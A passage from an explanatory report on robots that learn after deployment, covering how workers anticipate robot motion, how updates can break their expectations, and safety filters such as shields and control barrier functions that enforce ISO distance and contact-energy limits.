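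When researchers continually wiped the memory of a simpler version of VLRLA, its success rate fell to almost zero. The same version succeeded in about 55% of first attempts on one task and 65% on another when it started with an empty memory and could fill it as it worked. Continual wiping therefore does not restore the original robot. An inspector who wants to isolate the effect of past experience should clear the robot's memory before the test and let it store new experience, instead of blocking its memory.

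The researchers also copied a memory from one run into another, which raised the initial success rate from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on the other. Copying a memory can therefore have the same effect as a software update, and a manufacturer that reviews new parameters but not copied memories would miss the change.

Some systems keep only part of the robot's software fixed after deployment. Shi and colleagues describe DSRL, which leaves a diffusion or flow-matching policy unchanged but trains a second policy to choose the random numbers the first one starts from. RoboTTT compresses recent experience into "fast weights", which it changes during operation. In March 2026, the company Physical Intelligence announced a system that gives its models short-term and long-term memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Its later model π0.7 also takes images of intermediate goals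 and information about the attempt as inputs. A factory that buys a robot with "frozen weights" would still need to ask what else can change the robot's actions, and whether those changes reset between shifts.

VLRLA's long action chunks also delay its reaction to people within reach. In the plate experiment, each chunk lasts two seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second to travel 500 millimetres.

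### Planning around an unchanged policy

Experience can also improve a robot through software added around the policy. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on a policy's recorded successes and failures. One estimates whether the policy is still making progress. The other, a world model, predicts the result of a given action. When progress stalls, a planner tests many short action sequences in the world model, carries out the start of the best one and returns control to the policy.

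They tested this on a Franka arm that had to open a lunchbox with a soft cloth lid within 30 seconds. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 runs, which together took at most an hour. The researchers trained the two networks on these runs, along with the original 105 demonstrations and 45 minutes of additional teleoperation. With the planner, the arm succeeded in 60% of 50 runs. It succeeded in all 16 runs in which the monitor never triggered and in 14 of the 34 in which it did.

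The planner can also cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In 3,000 pairs of simulated runs, each pair starting from the same conditions with and without the planner, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It prevented 369 failures but caused 102, about one in 21 of the runs that succeeded without it. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper was holding a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

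Control engineers more often use this arrangement to keep a machine away from danger, but here the planner is designed only to make progress on the task. Its corrections are motions that the policy might never have produced, so test results for the frozen policy do not cover the combined system.

### Exploring in a learned simulator

The policy in *SafeDojo* (2026) explores only inside a world model, not on the job, so its mistakes while exploring cause no real collisions. The world model predicts video of what each action would lead to. For each group of tasks, the researchers trained it on 1,500 recordings from a conventional simulator, half of which contained collisions. One network rates each predicted run for progress, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle.

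Training compares 16 imagined runs at a time. It favours those with more progress than the group average and penalises those with more risk, using a weight *w* for the risk. After each update, the weight changes to

*w* ← max(0, *w* + 0.05(*c̄* − 0.2))

where *c̄* is the group's average predicted risk. If *c̄* is 0.4, for example, the weight rises by 0.01. With only 20 to 100 updates in all, the starting value makes a large difference. On one simulated task, the share of runs that succeeded without a collision was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

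The researchers then tested the policies on real Franka arms, with ten runs on each of five tasks and a box in the robot's way. The table shows the number of runs out of 50.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
| WoVR, trained in a world model for success alone | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA, trained in simulation with a safety cost | 20 | 18 |
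| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR's training more than tripled the number of completed tasks, but the arm hit the box in two thirds of its successful runs. With SafeDojo, the arm hit the box in only three of 38 successful runs. Both methods explored in a world model, so the difference probably comes from SafeDojo's penalty for contact.

In simulations with obstacles in unfamiliar places, SafeDojo's advantage shrank. It completed 49.6% of runs without a collision, against 49.5% for SafeVLA. Its collision labels record only whether contact happened, so training treats a light brush and a hard blow the same. Wang and colleagues add that realistic images of cloth and fluids are hard to produce with world models. A worker's reaction to the arm would probably be at least as hard to predict.

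After this training, SafeDojo's policy is fixed. A manufacturer could repeat the training with recordings from a workplace and install the result as a new release.

### People near the robots

People took part in most of these experiments, but mainly as teachers and operators. The table shows what they did and which contacts the published measurements cover.

| System | What people did | Contacts counted |
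|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Demonstrated tasks and corrected the robot | None in the headline results |
| ReF-HIL | Demonstrated tasks and corrected the arm with a controller | None in its three main measures |
| CogRun | No role described near the robot | Collisions with obstacles |
| VLRLA | Operated and corrected the arm to produce training data | None |
| Back on Track | Demonstrated the task and operated the arm remotely | None |
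| SafeDojo | Provided collision-free demonstrations | Contact with a box |

RECAP was tested in the most realistic settings, homes and a factory, where other people may well have been nearby. But throughput, task failures and hours of operation do not measure how close anyone came to the robot or whether it touched them. None of the results above comes from a test in which a robot touched a person, or in which someone reached into its path while it was learning.

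The commercial evidence suggests that companies retrain their models between releases. A partner quoted by Physical Intelligence uses that company's models to pack e-commerce orders, and reports clear improvements at customers' sites with each new generation, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. Neither this account nor any of the research above documents a commercial robot that updates its own parameters at a customer's site. Such robots may still exist, since companies don't have to publish how their products learn.

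## Can the people beside the robot anticipate what it will do?

An engineer can predict a robot's behaviour from logs, test results and the policy itself, but a worker beside it has only their own experience of it. If an arm takes the same contorted path to a cup on every run, an engineer who can replay its commands can predict that path, but someone watching may not know which cup it is heading for until it arrives. A worker who has taken 10,000 brackets from an arm without trouble may feel sure of its next move, although that record cannot rule out rare dangerous failures.

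Eder and colleagues note that people tend to credit a moving machine with human social abilities if it seems to adapt. People then form an intuitive expectation of how it will behave, and only experience can modify that expectation. If the robot changes, some of that experience is out of date.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people often confuse. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

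Suppose the handover arm has to fetch a bracket from one of two trays, and the worker needs to know which tray so they can pick up the matching screws. A straight reach to the right-hand tray is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach to the left-hand one. If the arm swings out to the right, the worker can identify the tray sooner, although they would not have expected that path.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to take the path with the lowest cost, such as the shortest one. In simplified form, an observer who has seen part of the path believes in each possible goal *G* with probability

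P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) e^(−*D*)

Here P(*G*) is the observer's belief before the arm moves. *D* is the detour, the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of the path so far instead of by the best path from the start.

In one example, two trays are 20 centimetres apart and the robot's gripper starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. Halfway through a straight reach to the right-hand tray, the gripper has made no detour if that tray is the goal, but a detour of 4.4 centimetres if the goal is the left-hand tray. If an observer treats a path as about 2.7 times less likely for every 4 centimetres of detour, and both trays were equally likely at first, the observer is now 75% sure that the goal is the right-hand tray. If the gripper has instead moved directly in front of that tray by the halfway point, the observer is 89% sure. This path is only about 1 centimetre longer overall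 than the straight reach.

It is hard to find out what people expect a robot to do. In online experiments with 432 recruits, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people rated the direct path as closer to their expectations for a simulated dot and a human arm, but not for HERB, a two-armed research robot. They then asked five more people how HERB would reach for a bottle. Each imagined a different path, and in one HERB moved a single joint at a time. They concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to its particular observer, which is an argument for some learning after delivery.

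*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared predictable and legible motion with 18 people who filled tea orders beside the robot HERB. HERB reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. The whole task was not significantly faster, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage.

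Participants also worked with "functional" motion, which only has to reach the goal without a collision. The researchers chose misleading paths in advance and used the same ones for everyone, so an engineer could have predicted every movement. Participants took much longer to identify the cup, and some thought the robot was choosing at random or trying to trick them. A reward based only on task success would not discourage motion like this.

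### How people adjust to a robot that stays the same

A fixed policy gives workers a chance to learn how the robot moves. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested how well people do this by showing 25 participants videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions. Before and after watching the videos, participants saw three different motions for a given scene and chose the one they expected. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, while guessing would give 33%.

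Accuracy reached 84% in scenes that participants had seen in the videos but did not improve for bottle positions they had not seen. For a less natural motion, which used the shoulder more and the wrist less, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. Showing 21 or 29 examples did not help further. Participants who had watched the more natural motion nonetheless rated their confidence in predicting the robot at 5.8 out of 7.

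Another 16 people then stood beside the real robot, as close as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. Before watching the videos, they stood about 84 centimetres away on average, although the arm could touch someone at 114 centimetres. After watching, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. The new average closely matched the safe distance for the motion they had watched, but eight of the 16 stood too close.

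Even when a robot's policy is fixed, its test results depend on where people stand. Suppose the handover arm swings 75 centimetres to the side on one reach in 1,000. The swing would miss a newcomer standing 84 centimetres away but hit an experienced worker standing 65 centimetres away. Engineers who tested the policy only with newcomers would therefore underestimate the risk to experienced workers. They would need to repeat the staged trials at the distances people keep after some months on the job.

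Workers may also check the robot less often. Participants in the tea study looked back to confirm their guess, but they had seen only a few orders. Someone who has seen thousands of correct reaches will probably stop looking back.

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it could prevent this excess of trust. Five of the eight people who watched the natural motion stood too close, compared with three of the eight who watched the less natural one, but with groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference. But *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which unexpected motion startled people into involuntary movements, which could put a hand in the robot arm's path. Participants quickly got used to the robot's motion, and age, gender and profession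 made no significant difference.

### When the person and the robot both adapt

If the robot learns during operation, the worker and the robot may both adjust at once. Suppose the arm offers a bracket 10 centimetres to the left of the worker's hand. Before the next handover, the worker closes a fraction *a* of the gap and the arm closes a fraction *b*, so a gap of *d* becomes

(1 − *a* − *b*) *d*

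A fixed arm corrects none of the gap (*b* = 0), so a worker who corrects all of it (*a* = 1) meets the bracket next time. If both correct fully, they swap places and the gap is again 10 centimetres, but on the other side. Two people trying to pass each other in a corridor can have the same problem. The pair coordinates best if the arm corrects only the part of the gap that the worker will not, so the arm needs an estimate of how far the worker will adapt.

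*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) describes a robot that estimates whether a person is willing to change goals. In shared autonomy, a person steers the robot while software contributes to its motion. If the person steers towards a goal that is worse for the task, the robot tries to guide them to the better one, but gives way if they seem unwilling to change. The researchers compared this robot with one that always helped people reach their chosen goal and one that always headed for the better goal.

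Participants performed worst with the robot that always followed their choice, because they guided it to the worse goal. They also gave this robot the highest trust ratings, though not significantly higher than those for the mutually adapting robot. They trusted the mutually adapting robot more than the one that ignored their choice. High trust is therefore weak evidence that a person and a robot are working well together.

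A worker's impression that a robot is adapting may not be reliable. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with a robot designed to help older people with heavy lifting. Completing the task successfully raised participants' trust and made them rate the robot as more adaptive. A worker might similarly think a robot arm is adjusting to them after a run of smooth handovers, even if it stopped learning before deployment.

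People's beliefs about a partner can also affect how well they work with it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), which did not use a physical robot, some teams included a human expert presented as an AI. These teams performed worse and gained less from experience than teams of people who knew that all their partners were human. There was no significant difference on easy tasks. This suggests that a worker may adapt more slowly to a robot than to an equally skilled colleague, so a designer who assumes the same rate for both could set *b* too low.

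The gains in these studies concern performance and trust. They do not show that mutual adaptation reduces dangerous contact.

### Updates that break expectations

An update can make a system better on average but harder to work with. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied people who used advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. To decide when to follow the advice, they had to learn where the classifier tended to be wrong. They learned this more easily when its errors depended on few conditions and did not occur at random.

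Halfway through the 150-round experiment, the researchers replaced a classifier that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams performed better after the update if it was compatible, meaning that the new version stayed right where the old one had been right. Team performance fell if the new version made errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old one, even though the new version was more accurate overall.

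Suppose the handover arm behaves well in 80 of 100 common situations, and the worker has learned to watch it closely in the other 20. The table shows two possible updates.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures repaired | – | 5 | 15 |
| New failures introduced | – | 0 | 10 |
| Total failures in 100 situations | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Failures where the worker has stopped watching | 0 | 0 | 10 |

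Both updates reduce the failures from 20 to 15, so the success rate alone does not distinguish them. Bansal and colleagues found that training on more data can improve a classifier while leaving its compatibility surprisingly low.

Robot policies can change in the same way, although that study did not test robots. In the simulated camera tests described earlier, training on extra viewpoints helped with shifted cameras but lowered success from the original viewpoint. Someone who had used only the original viewpoint would see the robot get worse.

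A person can read a classifier's advice and reject it, but a robot arm may already be moving by the time the worker notices something wrong. The classifier study could not measure this problem. An update can also surprise the worker without adding any failures. If the old version always passed behind a coffee cup, the new one might still deliver the bracket but pass in front of the cup, where the worker rests a hand. A compatibility test for a robot should therefore compare paths and speeds as well as outcomes.

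### Signals, limits on change and retraining

Legible motion is one way to announce intent, and the tea study shows that it can help people coordinate with a real robot. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people a simulated dot whose path departed from the expected one by different amounts. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer, but more exaggeration brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, the most exaggerated path made them less confident and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. The planner in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the path may depart from the expected one.

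That planner knows the goal and calculates the whole path in advance. A VLA that issues half a second of motion at a time has no complete path to adjust, so designers would have to train it to move legibly or add a separate signal, such as a lamp on the chosen tray. The lamp would have to show what the policy is about to do, because VLAs sometimes fail to follow their instructions. If the instruction controlled the lamp, a worker avoiding the lit tray could reach into the one the arm was about to enter. Eder and colleagues consider clear signals more important when a robot chooses between tasks and its next action is uncertain, and EU law requires some machines to communicate their planned actions.

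Developers can also limit how much an update changes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty during retraining for errors that the old version did not make. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts this trade-off to each user, again for classifiers. The average improvement across six groups of users ranged from −6.4% to 10.2%, depending on the method. If a robot's updates were personalised, a worker who moved to a colleague's bench would find an arm that behaved differently.

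Engineers could limit how far the path of a robot's gripper may move from the version a worker last used. The familiarization study suggests that they should not rely on workers to notice the change. Its test motions differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow, yet after training people still failed to pick the right one 23% of the time. Hamad and colleagues describe a limit that does not require the worker to predict the path. Their Expectable Motion Unit uses experiments on robot speed and distance from people to keep the probability of a startled movement within a chosen range.

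Workers can also retrain after an update. The familiarization results show that watching a robot helps people learn its motion, but those participants were seeing HERB's motion for the first time. People who have to unlearn an older version may find it harder. Of the participants who had watched the less natural motion, 48% still picked the more natural one when given the choice, and 43% picked the one they had just watched. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) proposes teaching unnatural motions through planned sequences of repeated and varied examples.

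Since watching the robot also brought people closer to it, retraining for workers should cover how far the arm can reach as well as how it usually moves. The first familiarization study took participants 50 minutes on average, including the tests. A factory could make time for that after each release, but if the arm updated every night, repeating the session each morning would take up about a tenth of an eight-hour shift.

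## Can safety be guaranteed whatever the learned policy does?

Testing alone cannot show that a learned policy fails less than once in a million hours, and the people beside a robot cannot always anticipate its motion. A manufacturer can avoid relying on such tests or on people's anticipation by treating the policy as untrusted and adding a safety filter. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks any that would violate a safety condition. Unlike the failure monitors described earlier, the filter does not have to detect whether the task is going wrong.

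The filter's calculation uses the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, not the policy's parameters. If it is correct for the frozen handover arm, it is also correct for an arm that retrains every night or tries actions at random, so nobody has to repeat the proof after an update.

### Keeping a distance

The usual safety conditions for robots beside people come from ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots. Its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company. ISO (2025) published the new edition of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025, and Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* calls it the first major revision since 2011.

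One safety rule, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact with a person if it is gentle enough.

For the distance rule, suppose the handover arm moves at 1.0 metre per second towards a worker who walks towards it at 1.6. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes uniformly for 0.3 seconds. In simplified form, the required distance has four parts:

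- The worker covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres before the arm is still.
- The arm covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before the brakes act.
- It covers another ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking.
- Engineers add 0.30 metres for errors in measuring positions and for a hand that reaches ahead of the body.

The total is 1.19 metres, and more than half of it comes from the worker's movement. If the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second with the same brakes, it stops in half the time, and the distance falls to 0.79 metres.

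In the familiarization study described earlier, people chose to stand about 65 to 84 centimetres from a robot arm. At those distances, an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second would have to stop. It could hold out a bracket, because a stationary arm satisfies the rule, but it could not move again until the worker had withdrawn their hand.

### Limiting the energy of a contact

Close work therefore usually depends on the second rule. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation of this rule on the final draft of ISO 10218-2, which limits force, pressure and energy for each part of the body. A hand caught between the gripper and the bench cannot move away from the force. In experiments the paper cites, safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher when the person was free to move.

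The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², where *m* is its effective mass at the point of contact, so an energy limit *E* allows a speed of up to √(2*E*/*m*). The table converts some of the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use into speeds, using the effective mass of 4.26 kilograms they calculated for the tip of their robot arm.

| Contact | Limit if trapped | Speed if trapped | Limit if free to move | Speed if free to move |
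|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against a hand | 0.49 J | 480 mm/s | 0.49 J | 480 mm/s |
| Edge against a hand | 0.02 J | 97 mm/s | 0.375 J | 420 mm/s |
| Blunt part against the chest | 1.6 J | 870 mm/s | 1.6 J | 870 mm/s |
| Edge against the chest | 0.02 J | 97 mm/s | 0.2 J | 310 mm/s |
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 J | 230 mm/s | 0.11 J | 230 mm/s |

If the bracket in the gripper has a sharp edge, the arm may have to slow from 420 to 97 millimetres per second whenever it could trap the worker's hand against the bench. The draft standard also offered a simpler option of capping speed at 250 millimetres per second. At that speed the arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, nearly seven times the limit for an edge that traps a hand. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the cap does not guarantee safety for sharp tools or heavy robots.

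Their own limits are also uncertain. Studies differ widely on when people start to feel pain. No ISO standard gave force limits for sharp contacts when they wrote, so they relied on laboratory injury experiments, and they assume that human skin behaves like dew claws, an animal tissue.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A filter that rejects an action needs a safe alternative. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a general arrangement for this, called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify separately, can take over. A decision module monitors the machine's state and chooses which controller to use. The complex controller can then contain any amount of learning, provided the other two parts are correct.

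The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller early enough for the fallback to succeed. The arm in the distance example travels 25 centimetres after the decision to stop. If the module switches only when the gripper is 20 centimetres from a resting hand, the gripper will hit the hand however well the fallback controller brakes. Engineers therefore have to calculate the states from which the fallback can succeed, and the module has to switch before the robot leaves them. In the forest robot described earlier, CogRun's non-learning controller was the fallback, with a limit of 1.2 metres from obstacles.

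### Checking everywhere a person could be

The distance rule treats the robot and the person as two points moving towards each other. A more exact method calculates the reachable set, which is every position that a person or a robot could get to within a given time. A safety filter based on reachable sets is often called a shield.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for a six-jointed arm that learns by reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

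1. Five times a second, the policy chooses a position for the joints to move towards, and a planner calculates a path there.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next short piece of that path and adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a stop further along it.
3. It calculates the space the arm would sweep during both, and the space that the person's body could occupy by then if no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
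4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the next piece of the path.
5. If they overlap, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It continues only when it already has a checked way to stop, so it has one at every later moment. The argument holds for any sequence of requests from the policy, including random ones.

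Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. Each training run had 6,000 attempts at reaching a goal. With random goals, an unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts, and the shielded policy caused none. Both reached about 65% of the goals. The shielded policy failed mostly because the person was in the way, and in about 10% of attempts the simulated person walked into the stationary arm.

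In a second experiment, the person always blocked the shortest route. The unshielded policy collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. Each collision ended the attempt, so preventing collisions also gave the shielded policy more experience to learn from.

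By the 3/*N* rule, 6,000 attempts without a dangerous collision would only show that such collisions happen in fewer than about one in 2,000 attempts. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, and the simulation mainly tests whether the software implements the method correctly.

Thumm and colleagues later adapted the shield to allow gentle contact and ran it on a real arm. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling a module, and simulated how far the arm would get along its path under different rules. The table shows how far it got with a blunt tool, as a percentage of the distance it would cover with no protection.

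| Rule | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 250 millimetres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, so that no contact with a moving arm is possible | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, assuming that every contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy, checking whether a contact could trap someone | 92.6% |

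These people were working beside a stationary robot, so they had no reason to avoid it. When a person did the tasks beside the moving arm, the last rule still let the arm travel 93.7% of the distance, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. Letting the robot move more also matters for safety, because a factory may be tempted to switch off protection that stops the robot most of the time.

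### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function also lets the arm keep moving, by reducing its speed gradually as it nears a limit. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If *d* is the distance in metres between the gripper and the worker, and they should never be closer than 0.3 metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.3. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

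d*h*/d*t* ≥ −2*h*

This means that the smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly the arm may use it up. If the worker stands still, the margin shrinks at the arm's approach speed *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.3)

Suppose the policy commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 0.8 metres. The limit there is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0 metre per second, so the filter cuts the speed to that. At 0.55 metres the limit falls to 0.5 metres per second. The arm can keep approaching the 0.3-metre boundary but cannot cross it. Engineers also have to check that the motors can slow the arm this quickly. The required deceleration here is at most 2 metres per second squared, and the arm in the distance example can reach 3.3.

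The worker's speed counts towards the limit. If they approach at 0.6 metres per second, the arm may add only 0.4. If they approach at 1.6, the arm has to back away at 0.6, and if a wall or its own joints prevent that, no permitted action exists. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter for VLAs that triggers an emergency stop in such cases. It surrounds the gripper and each object with an ellipsoid and keeps the ellipsoids apart, but it doesn't cover the robot's elbow. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, so it could take account of the bracket. Both filters work with an existing VLA without retraining.

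### When the sensors or the assumptions are wrong

All these methods require the person's position. Thumm and colleagues measured positions with a motion-tracking system and note that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it. They assume limits on the measurement error and the delay. If the sensors in the distance example took 0.2 seconds longer to report, the worker and the arm would together cover another 0.52 metres, and the safe distance would rise from 1.19 to 1.71 metres. The calculation can allow for a known delay, but not for a worker whom no sensor detects, such as one hidden behind a crate.

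The published contact tests did not cover this weakness, because Thumm and colleagues entered the position of the body part by hand. They pressed the arm against a force sensor in 100 trials, with four tool shapes and five simulated body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. The trials show that the arm keeps to its energy limit when it is given the person's accurate position.

If a neural network finds the person in a camera image, the safety argument again depends on a learned component. Under the scheme in TR 5469, such a network would be part of the safety function, where the requirements are strictest. Companies are moving in this direction. Mint reports that the chip maker Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe.

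The model of the robot can be wrong as well. If a heavier part doubled the braking time, the arm would need 1.82 metres, and a filter set to 1.19 metres would react too late. The filter would also have to account for a worn brake that took longer to stop the arm. A robot that learns to pick up new objects is more likely to exceed the loads engineers planned for, so the filter may need new settings after an update even though its proof is unchanged.

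Other assumptions concern people. Thumm and Althoff assume a top speed of 2 metres per second and Thumm and colleagues assume 1.6, though both cite the same standard, ISO 13855. Someone who runs or lunges can exceed both speeds. Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact. If the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and a worker's hand comes towards it at 1.6, they meet at 2.1 metres per second. Collision energy grows with the square of this speed, so it would be about 18 times what the filter allowed for.

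In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) measure a possible impact by the difference between the robot's velocity and the person's, so an arm that moves along with a person's hand may touch it safely. Their robot, which helps people put on clothes, learns a model of how its user moves and accounts for the model's uncertainty when planning.

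In return, the guarantee is only probabilistic. It covers the whole period of operation, which is stronger than a guarantee for each step. If a robot had a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step, independently of the others, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. But the proof assumes that a person in the workspace always responds in the same way to the same positions, which is doubtful for a worker who is tired or distracted. It also assumes that nobody will get hurt once the robot has stopped.

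Because no real filter is perfect, the policy still affects the risk. In the safety argument described earlier, harm occurred at most once in a million hours partly because the policy made a dangerous movement no more than once in 100 hours. If retraining for speed raises that to once an hour, harm could occur once in 10,000 hours with the same protection. The required reliability also depends on the robot. According to IBF Solutions, the new ISO 10218-1 has a separate class for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only Performance Level b. That level permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures as level d.

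### Hazards that distance and force do not describe

Suppose the arm hands the worker a knife blade first. It approaches slowly, stops at the right distance and presses with almost no force. It satisfies both contact rules, but the worker cuts their palm when they close their hand. The danger comes from what the object is and how people take hold of it, and the calculation includes neither. A robot could also satisfy both rules while pouring hot soup over someone's lap from a safe distance or putting bleach in a drinking glass.

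Engineers could write a rule for knives, such as "keep the handle towards the person", if the robot can recognise a knife and tell which way it points. They would need a separate rule for each other hazard they thought of. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a filter that accepts rules in plain language. The filter uses two networks trained on camera images and written rules. One estimates whether the robot can still avoid breaking a rule, and the other proposes an action that would avoid breaking it. The paper examines how well a single filter can follow rules that were absent from its training.

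A learned filter covers more hazards than a shield but provides somewhat less certainty. A shield calculates where an arm will go from its measured motion, whereas a learned filter can misread a picture or a sentence, just as a policy can. Learned safety bounds therefore need their own evidence. A manufacturer could use both, with the learned filter detecting knives and a conventional filter having final control over speed and distance.

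### When a filter takes the policy outside its training data

A filter that alters an action can push the arm into unfamiliar states. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. The filter used a control barrier function. Each model learned from 200 demonstrations of a task, in one of three mixtures. The table shows how many of 20 runs finished the task without a collision.

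| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths only | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct paths only | On | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mostly varied paths, nothing in the way | On | 13 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Mostly paths around an obstacle | On | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 |

With direct demonstrations and no filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time, although π0.5 completed the sponge task in six runs and the drawer task in nine. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then completed each task only once. The proposed remedy is to demonstrate several ways of doing the task, so that the robot has seen more of the positions the filter may push it into.

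Huang and colleagues explain the remedy with a simple bound. Let *D*₀ measure how much the situations in the direct demonstrations differ from those the filtered robot meets, and let *D*₁ measure the same for the varied ones. If a fraction β of the training data is varied, the difference for the mixture is at most

(1 − β)*D*₀ + β*D*₁

With 150 varied demonstrations out of 200, β is 0.75. If *D*₁ is smaller than *D*₀, the bound is too. The bound assumes that the filtered robot meets a fixed set of situations, although retraining the policy would change them. It also covers only how well the data match those situations, so the evidence that the robot succeeds more often comes from the experiments.

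That evidence is fairly strong for these two tasks. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two remedies still gave π0.5 success rates of 50% and 60% on the sponge task, compared with 5% for direct demonstrations. Neither remedy made the filter unnecessary. With it switched off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

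None of the 240 filtered runs in the table had a collision. If the runs are independent, this is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1.3% by the 3/*N* rule. The filter relied on a neural network to find the obstacle in the camera image. It also had to avoid only objects, whereas a person can walk towards the arm.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a different remedy with people nearby. Their filter slows or stops the arm but never changes its path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

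In one task, a Franka arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and in 43% with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions the policy could not recover from. In two other tasks, the arm took a block from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The fork task was also tried with a real person, but those runs were not counted.

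Across all measured tasks, the success rate was 80% with the filter and 79% without it. The unfiltered policies broke a safety rule in every run, for 56% of the time on average, while the filtered policies never broke it. The rule counts any moment when the arm has too much energy and the person could reach it, whether or not the arm hits them.

Braking works well when the person in the way will soon move, but an arm that is only allowed to brake will wait behind a box until someone moves it. Swerving gets the arm past the box but may make its next movement harder for a bystander to predict. A manufacturer could have the arm brake for people and swerve around objects, if its sensors can reliably tell people from objects.

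### When stopping is dangerous

The proof for the shield depends on a state in which the robot can safely remain. For an arm bolted to a bench, this is standstill, unless the arm stops while pressing a hand against the bench, since it may then keep pressing. Thumm and colleagues' method limits the first impact, and they added a separate reaction to reduce the pressure afterwards.

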